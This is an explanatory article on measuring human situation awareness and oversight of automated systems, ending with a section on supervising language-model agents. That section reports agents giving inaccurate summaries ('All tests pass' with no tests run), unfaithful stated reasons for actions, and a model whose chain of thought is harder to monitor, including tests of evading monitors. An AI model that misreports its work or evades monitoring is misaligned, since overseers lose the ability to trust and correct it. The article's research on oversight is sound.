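Self-ratings are still easy to collect, and testers can use them to measure how confident an operator feels. An operator who answers half the probes wrong but rates her awareness as excellent is more worrying than one who knows her awareness is poor.

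#### Eyes and body

An eye tracker records where the operator looks, how long her gaze rests there and how often it moves. It can run throughout a mission without interrupting her. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that eye movements agree with other measures of awareness more reliably than any other bodily signal. The evidence on brain activity is promising but comes from few studies. Heart rate and skin conductance respond to workload and stress, but their link to awareness is uncertain.

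Even the eye-movement evidence is mixed. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, an earlier review found ten studies comparing eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation. An operator can look at a battery reading while thinking about something else. Even if she takes it in, a researcher cannot tell from her gaze whether she knows that the drone can no longer get home. Eye tracking is most useful for explaining probe results, for instance by showing that she never looked at the fog forecast.

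### Endsley's comparison and its critics

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, which Endsley published in *Human Factors* in 2021, is the largest comparison of the questioning methods and covers 243 studies. She calculated each method's sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which it detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had reason to expect, such as one between novices and experts.

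| Method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| SAGAT | 94% |
| Other real-time probes | 73% |
| SPAM | 64% |

The SAGAT figure comes from the 64 studies that used it as she intended, with real freezes, enough participants, and separate results for each level or question. Across all 152 studies that tested its sensitivity, the figure was 85.5 percent. Some of the difference is expected, because studies with too few participants often miss real effects.

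Critics have long objected that SAGAT tests memory, since operators answer with the screens blank. Endsley replies that the studies showed no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. In her earlier experiments, people could still report what they knew five or six minutes after the simulation froze.

The other common objection is that freezes disrupt the work. None of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload from SAGAT found any, whereas six of the 15 that looked for it with SPAM did. SPAM's questions add to the work because the task continues while operators answer them. The SAGAT evidence that freezes are harmless is weaker than it sounds, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

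*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticizes how Endsley combined the results, focusing on her claim that awareness scores predict performance. She gave a paper the highest score if at least one correlation between awareness and performance was statistically significant, no matter how many others were not. To estimate the size of the relationship, she averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

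If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, one test has a 41 percent chance of reaching significance. With three independent tests, the chance that at least one reaches significance rises to 79 percent, so the method looks better when researchers calculate more correlations.

Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed 38 of the papers, using all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. The average correlation between awareness and performance fell from 0.46 to 0.29, which means that differences in awareness account for about 8 percent of the variation in performance. Even this average may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned results without giving figures, usually because the results were not significant.

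Endsley had justified the selection by pointing out that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. For example, knowing when fog will arrive does not help an operator recognise a person in a thermal image. But a researcher should decide which questions are relevant before seeing which ones correlate with performance.

Bakdash and colleagues did not recalculate the sensitivity figures, though they say that Endsley used the same "at least one" rule for them. If two displays are equally good and a study compares them on ten independent questions, at least one question has a 40 percent chance of showing a significant difference. Under that rule, this false alarm would count as a success for the measure.

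SAGAT is still the best starting point for a simulator test, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* also recommends it. The 94 percent figure is not the probability that SAGAT will identify an operator who has lost track of the situation. Awareness also predicts performance only loosely, so an operator who scores well may still miss a failure.

### Writing probes for both kinds of awareness

A tester who works from the list of global and local items needs questions about both, at all three levels. Suppose the search with four drones freezes at 16:12. The planner has just sent drone 1 from the ridge to the quarry. These six questions would do:

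| Level | Global probe and answer | Local probe and answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceiving | What did the police report? *A farmer saw the walker heading for the quarry.* | Who is controlling drone 1? *The planner.* |
| 2. Understanding | Which unsearched place is now the likeliest? *The quarry.* | Why did the planner not send drone 3? *Its battery is too low.* |
| 3. Projecting | When will fog reach the ridge? *About 16:40.* | Where will drone 1 be at 16:20? *At the quarry.* |

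Testers should ask about the environment and the agent in separate questions. "Will drone 1 get back to the ridge before the fog?" is a good question for a pilot study, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the operator misjudged the drone or the weather.

The answers also have to change from one freeze to the next. If the planner controls every drone throughout the test, an operator can learn to answer "the planner" without looking. Yes-or-no questions are also risky, because someone who guesses will get about half of them right.

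People using either display must also be able to find or work out the answers. For instance, an operator whose display does not give the reason for a route change could open drone 3's battery menu to work it out. The status-only group in the squad robot study could not always find or work out the answers.

The tester should write the answer key beforehand, including how far off an answer can be and still count as correct. If the forecast is for 16:40, any answer from 16:35 to 16:45 might count.

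### Why one total misleads

Every operator answers six questions at each of the four freezes, for a total of 12 global and 12 local questions. Suppose a team tests the search with and without a new display that explains what the planner is doing, and gets these average scores. The numbers are invented.

| | Global, out of 12 | Local, out of 12 | Total, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 9 | 5 | 14 |
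| With the display | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Change | −2 | +5 | +3 |

With the display, the operators know less about the valley than they did before. They can explain why drone 1 went to the quarry, but they are more likely to have missed the helicopter. If the team reports only the total awareness score, which rose from 58 to 71 percent, readers won't see this loss.

Weighting the scores does not solve the problem. If a global point is worth *w* local points, the display changes the total by 5 − 2*w*, so the total rises if *w* is less than 2.5 and falls if it is more. The team cannot find the right *w* by experiment, because it depends on what the operator has to do next. The operator may most need to know about the planner if it crashes, or about a helicopter if one flies into the search area.

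The team should compare the two displays within each column, but not one column with the other. The team cannot conclude from the 9 and the 5 in the first row that operators knew more about the valley than about the planner, because the global questions may have been easier.

A small test can miss the loss of global awareness. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and different people use each display. With eight people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in global awareness runs from about −4.1 to +0.1, so the team cannot rule out zero change. The local gain of 5 points is clear even with groups this small. The team would then report a significant improvement in local awareness and "no significant effect" on global awareness, and the display would look harmless. With 20 people per group, the interval for the global change narrows to about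 −3.3 to −0.7, and the loss is clear.

The next step is to find out which global questions people got wrong. If those questions were all about the fog, moving one line of text might fix the display. If they covered many parts of the map, the display is probably taking too much of people's attention.

### A robot dog, a headset and a phone

In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) tested whether augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the world, helps people keep track of both a robot and the room around them. They used a real robot and scored the two kinds of awareness separately.

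Thirty people each worked with a robot dog in a cluttered room, about 9 by 7 metres, that stood in for a collapsed building. The robot went ahead and scanned ten tables to find the five where the person had work to do. The person followed, did a word puzzle at each of those five tables, and had to watch for hazards on the way.

Fifteen people used an augmented-reality headset that showed a red ball above the robot (visible even through obstacles), arrows on the floor for the robot's path, a dashed line to the next table, and a small map in the corner. The other 15 had the same information on a phone map. They also wore the headset, without the graphics, so that it could track their eyes.

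The experimenters froze the task three times, each time just as something happened. First a remote-controlled car drove out from behind a table. Later the person approached an obstacle at head height, and finally a stranger walked in looking at a phone. Each time the headset turned white, the robot stopped, and the participant answered three questions about the room and three about the robot. The first set went roughly like this:

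| Level | Room | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceiving | Which way was the car moving? | Where was the robot relative to you? |
| 2. Understanding | Was the car heading for your path? | Was the robot getting closer or farther away? |
| 3. Projecting | Would it cross ahead of you or behind you? | Could the robot hit you if you stood still? |

The headset helped people perceive the robot. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users (p = 0.02). The headset did not help them understand what the robot was doing or predict what it would do next. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the nine questions about the room.

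The advantage in perceiving the robot comes mainly from that one question. The researchers tested three perception questions about the robot separately, and the usual strict correction for three tests would raise the p-value to 0.06. They suggest that the other two questions were poor tests, because one was easy and, at the last freeze, people could hear the robot walking nearby. The study also found no detectable effect of the headset on awareness of the room, but with 15 people per group it could have missed one.

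#### Where the freed attention went

The eye tracker shows why the headset did not improve awareness of the room. Headset users spent much less time on the map, but the graphics took up nearly all the time they saved. A fixation is a moment when the gaze rests on one spot, and these are the average shares of fixation time for the 28 people with usable data:

| Looking at | Headset | Phone |
|---|---|---|
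| Map | 35.0% | 64.7% |
| Graphics overlaid on the room | 28.3% | none |
| The room itself | 29.8% | 29.4% |

People in this experiment looked up from the map, but at the arrows and the red ball rather than their surroundings, even though designers often argue that such graphics let people keep their eyes on the world. Qu and colleagues had already dimmed the graphics and kept the paths still so that they would attract less attention. They now advise using fewer graphics, perhaps with a sign at each turn instead of a continuous line on the floor.

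Headset users also moved their eyes faster between targets before the first freeze, and this statistically explained why more of them knew where the robot was. That explanation is tentative because the confidence interval for the effect, 0.003 to 0.382, barely excludes zero.

Headset users agreed less that the interface drew their attention away from their surroundings (p = 0.05). They were also somewhat more confident of noticing unexpected changes, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). But their answers about the room were no better, so the researchers might have reached a different conclusion if they had relied on ratings.

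### Making the agent fail without warning

Probes test what an operator knows when asked. To test how the operator would respond to a real failure without being prompted, a tester also needs to make the agent fail during a simulated mission and watch what the operator does.

For the drone search, the tester might make the planner stop updating drone 2's route without triggering an alert. The map looks normal, but the drone will fly past the point from which it can still get home. The tester decides in advance what counts as a correct response, in this case turning drone 2 back before 16:23:00. The record for one operator might look like this:

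| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:21:00 | The planner stops updating the route |
| 16:21:50 | The operator opens drone 2's menu |
| 16:22:05 | She tells a colleague that the route looks wrong |
| 16:22:40 | She turns the drone back |

She detected the failure 65 seconds after it began and corrected it at 100 seconds, with 20 seconds to spare. Recording both times helps identify why a response was slow. A long delay before detection suggests a problem with the display or her attention, while a long delay between detection and correction suggests a problem with the controls, her training or her understanding of what has failed.

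The main result should be the share of operators who acted correctly in time. If 14 of 20 do so, three act too late and three never act, an average response time would have to leave out the last three. A display that only the quickest operators could use would therefore have the best average.

The tester should also count unnecessary interventions. An operator who takes control every few minutes will catch nearly every failure but get little searching done. The mission should therefore include moments when the planner does something surprising but correct, such as leaving a promising area because a helicopter is approaching.

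Adding a problem in the environment, such as a helicopter that the planner cannot detect, is also useful. An operator who notices the frozen route but misses the helicopter is more aware of the agent than of the environment, like the group with the new display in the worked example.

#### What actions leave out

Green, Armstrong and Mantua warn that behaviour is only indirect evidence of awareness. An operator may turn a drone back for the wrong reason, or know that something is wrong and not know which button to press. To check what operators understand, a tester can freeze the simulation for half of them 30 seconds after the failure and ask what is happening, while the others carry on. Answering questions about the planner will probably make those operators watch it more closely, so their later responses should not count.

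Different measures can also give different results. *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Kim, 2021) compared 22 teams of people working with simulated robotic vehicles. Some teams got a detailed list of each person's tasks, and others got only a brief description of the mission. The teams with detailed lists responded better to artillery calls, but the two groups did not differ in their handling of unexpected disruptions, their accuracy in filling in a map, or their SAGAT scores. Whether a tester would have recommended the detailed lists could therefore have depended on which measure they used.

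For live exercises, where even a simulated failure could be dangerous, Green, Armstrong and Mantua suggest scoring the accuracy, completeness and speed of the reports that soldiers already send their commanders. A search operator's radio messages to the ground teams could be scored the same way. The idea is untested, and it would miss anything the operator knows but has no reason to report.

#### Why failures must be rare

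Operators who have just seen the planner fail will expect it to fail again, like the drivers who responded faster to their second takeover. Rare events are also easier to miss, even when people are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for targets. People missed about 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

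The first failure each operator meets is therefore the most informative, and ideally it is the only one in her test. It should come after a long stretch of normal work. Even then, a volunteer in a laboratory expects something to happen. An employer can do better by telling operators that a failure will occur sometime during the year, without saying when, and then putting it into one of many routine simulator sessions.

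Testing each operator with only one failure requires many operators, because the miss rate may be above zero even if everyone in the test catches the failure. At 95 percent confidence, the highest miss rate *m* consistent with no misses among *n* operators satisfies (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Operators tested, all successful | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
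| 300 | 1% |

If all ten operators in a test catch the failure, the result is thus still compatible with one in four operators missing it. Few teams can test 300 people, so testing alone usually cannot show that operators will catch nearly every failure. A design that depends on them doing so needs a backup that does not involve the operator.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

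- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may come to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The first three items are mostly about local awareness. Article 14 does not mention awareness of the environment separately, although an overseer often needs it to judge whether an output is wrong. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

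These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or drones, which have their own safety laws, and the Act excludes military systems altogether.

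Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it does not prescribe a test of awareness, a minimum score or a maximum response time. It also does not specify how many operators must notice a failure, or how soon.

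## Supervising software agents built on language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Coding agents write and test software, research agents find information and write it up, and computer-use agents click through websites and programs as a person would. The user types an instruction, and the agent may take dozens or hundreds of actions before it reports back.

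*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Over three months, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. A typical stretch lasts less than a minute, but a user who starts a long one will probably do something else while it runs.

### What the supervisor has to know

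Global awareness here covers the state of the codebase (the files that make up a program), the accounts and data the agent can reach, and the outside systems it can change. Local awareness covers the agent's current subtask, assumptions, and permissions, and when it will stop to ask.

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells a coding agent to remove customer accounts that nobody has used for three years.

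| Level | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceiving | The login saved on her computer opens the live database | The agent has written a script that deletes accounts |
| 2. Understanding | Some customers order by phone and never log in | The agent counts an account as unused if nobody has logged in |
| 3. Projecting | Deleting those customers would stop this month's invoices | The agent will run the script next, without asking |

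If she knows only the global items, she may expect to be asked before anything happens to the data. If she knows only the local items, she may let the script run because she thinks the login opens a test copy.

The agent's assumptions are the easiest thing for a supervisor to miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a computer-use agent and asked them how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the people affected noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two people noticed.

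Before the agent starts, the developer can reduce what she has to monitor. If she gives it a login that opens only a test copy of the database, she no longer has to watch which database it is using. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Most of the research concerns the last two.

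### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code long asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most requests, and the approval rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading them. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the dangerous command came early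 in the session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic published these figures to launch a product that replaces the requests, and the testers were not risking their own code. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose the timing at random, so the people who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. But the decline is what we would expect from research on complacency in flight simulators, and a catch rate of one in seven is poor even on the most favorable interpretation.

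People examine plans more closely. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Some may just prefer a different approach, but they must have read enough of the plan to decide that.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt it more often. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 or more sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the February study. Interruptions rise from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.

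Experienced users seem to move from checking every step to watching for trouble, but this is weak evidence that they are more vigilant. Once users turn approvals off, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic also notes, in the study text reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have changed the setting to suit themselves.

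Most corrections come after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns but pushed back on 45.7 percent, usually by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, so a supervisor who waits for a question may not get one.

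### Errors that look like success

People can push back only if they notice that something is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study in which 36 people each did six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

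Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair.

| Group or situation | Silent defects fixed |
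|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39% |
| Advanced programmers | 57% |
| Task straight after a visible failure | 50% |
| Visible failure, then one correct task, then the silent defect | 9% |

Skill in Python correlated with catching defects, but experience with AI agents did not. This is only a correlation in a small sample (six beginners and seven advanced programmers), but it fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills that automation gives them no reason to practise. One person the same team interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

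The last two rows suggest that a visible failure makes people more watchful for about one task. They are based on 12 of 24 defects and 1 of 11, and the 11 came from only six people. Over the whole experiment, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and they may also go much longer between failures than these participants did.

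People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their ratings of how confident they felt. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for defects people caught and 3.49 for those they missed. A team lead deciding whether to trust a colleague's approval therefore has reason to ask what the colleague checked.

### When output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it joins the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

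| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed at all | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

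The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there are now 310. About 99 of those go in without human review, nine times the earlier 11. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. Reviewers are doing more work than before, but the code is growing faster than they can read it.

Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI code more than human code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging. Reviewers who approve a pull request without commenting may also have read it carefully.

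The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and the researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But people undo a change only after they notice a problem, and the measures left out service failures, how hard the code will be to maintain, and what the developers knew. Code review is one way programmers learn what their colleagues have changed, so a team that skips a third of it probably has less global awareness of its own code. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may see smaller changes.

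*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider survey of public AI projects, suggests that the problem is the number of agents each person runs. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. For those with traces of AI, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that difference vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. Such contributors' rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, so the fleets do not fully explain their low rate.

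AI code review doesn't necessarily make it easier for developers to keep up. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used it did not report less difficulty doing so.

### Plans, logs and summaries

A supervisor who has been away can read the agent's plan, the log of its actions or its closing summary. The log is the most complete, but it is long and repetitive. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays on 12 people, participants recognised wrong answers at quite different rates:

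| Display | Wrong answers recognised |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Written summary with links to evidence | 52% |
| List of requirements and of the agent's assumptions | 65% |

The ranking of the displays is tentative because each was used with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the agent's steps, which can be reasonable even when a detail such as a price is wrong.

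The researchers then linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and tested this combination against the log alone with 12 new people. Those who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the combination and 271 with the log alone. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent with the combination and 73 percent without it. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence was higher with the combination, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The display put a green tick beside each requirement recorded as met in the agent's log, even when it had not been met, and the researchers suspect that the ticks made people more confident.

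Closing summaries leave out even more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared summaries with logs in an earlier release of the *SWE-chat* data. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, and on average the summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Any useful summary has to omit most actions, but some summaries also made claims that the logs did not support. One ended with "All tests pass" although the agent had run no tests.

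Agents also skipped about 28 percent of the steps in their stated plans. Skipping steps isn't necessarily a fault, and sessions with more departures from the plan did not need more human correction later. But the further the work departed from the plan, the more the summary tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. A developer who approved the plan may therefore see that the summary matches it and wrongly conclude that the agent did what it proposed.

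An interface can help by marking where the log differs from the plan and by flagging any claim about tests that don't appear in the log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes at once, so the user can judge related actions together.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

In older automation, designers choose what produces each part of the display. For example, a sensor on a valve switches on a lamp, and an engineer can test whether the lamp matches the state of the valve. A language model generates an explanation of its action the same way it generates the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that the explanation is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it describes what led to the action.

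Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two 2023 studies in which models' stated reasoning could differ from the process that produced their answers. In one, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

An unfaithful reason can still be useful. Suppose the agent tells the shop's developer that it is deleting an account because nobody has logged in for three years. She can check the login records and use what she finds to decide about that account, even if the agent is deleting it for another reason. But to predict what the agent will do next, she needs the real cause. If it is deleting the account because the record makes a test fail, it may delete an active customer's account tomorrow for the same reason. An unfaithful explanation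 therefore does most harm to level 3 of local awareness, and reading it may make the developer feel she understands the agent better.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. AI developers check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains such signs. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

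OpenAI says its concern about Astra evading monitors rests largely on tests in which it told the model to do so. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. The finding about evasion therefore means Astra's reasoning would provide less evidence if something went wrong, not that more is going wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried more about later models, whose reasoning might become completely unreadable to people.

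The effect on an ordinary supervisor is indirect, because she may never see the full chain of thought. Agents often display only part of it or a condensed version. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that the chain of thought helped only when people could keep up with it and understand it. She can rely more on records that do not depend on the agent's account: the log kept by the software that runs the agent, the test results, the agent's permissions, and the state of the database before and after. These show what the agent did and what it could do, but not why it acted as it did.

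### Approval at every step or supervision by exception

Approving every step lets users stop harmful actions in time and catch mistakes before the agent builds on them. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier work in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps, not just the end result, because one early error can force a restart.

Reading every request from an agent takes a lot of attention. Someone who gets 100 requests a day and reads each for 20 seconds spends 33 minutes on them, and most people will not keep that up. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* felt that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

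In supervision by exception, the agent carries on unless something triggers a check. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026, uses a second AI program to review each action. In the test with 1,053 people, this program blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The people caught only six that it had missed, so having both check every command would have raised the share only to 89.6 percent.

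About one dangerous command in ten still got past both, and under supervision by exception nobody would be looking at it. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the user takes over approvals only when the agent is already having trouble. None of the studies of language-model agents described here tested such a handover.

It is better to intervene in routine work only when a problem appears and to require approval only for the few actions that matter most. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends approval for high-impact actions and preferring reversible ones, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Approval requests could be rare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands of an irreversible type, such as deleting whole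 folders, among 355,942 actions, or about one for every five sessions. Payments, emails and changes to permissions would add to that number.

Some of the advice for supervisors has direct support from these agents, and some still rests on robots, vehicles and simulators:

| Advice | Evidence from language-model agents | Evidence carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval rarely | Testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests | Complacency in flight simulation |
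| Limit the output per supervisor | A smaller share of changes got human review as volume grew | Fan-out and waiting times for robots |
| Give short reasons that she can check | None that isolates the effect | The first convoy experiment |
| Have her do some of the work by hand | Better programmers caught more defects, in a small sample | Manual periods improved monitoring in flight simulation |
| Alert her, then summarise what changed | None for the handover itself | Alerts in the wildfire simulation |

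When the agent asks for approval, its request should contain the facts the decision depends on. The shop's developer can learn almost nothing from "Run cleanup.py?" A better version would be "Delete 1,240 accounts from the LIVE database? Rule: no login for three years. 400 of them ordered by phone this year. No backup since Monday." The agent can supply the rule, but a separate program should look up which database is affected, which accounts have recent orders, and when the last backup was made.
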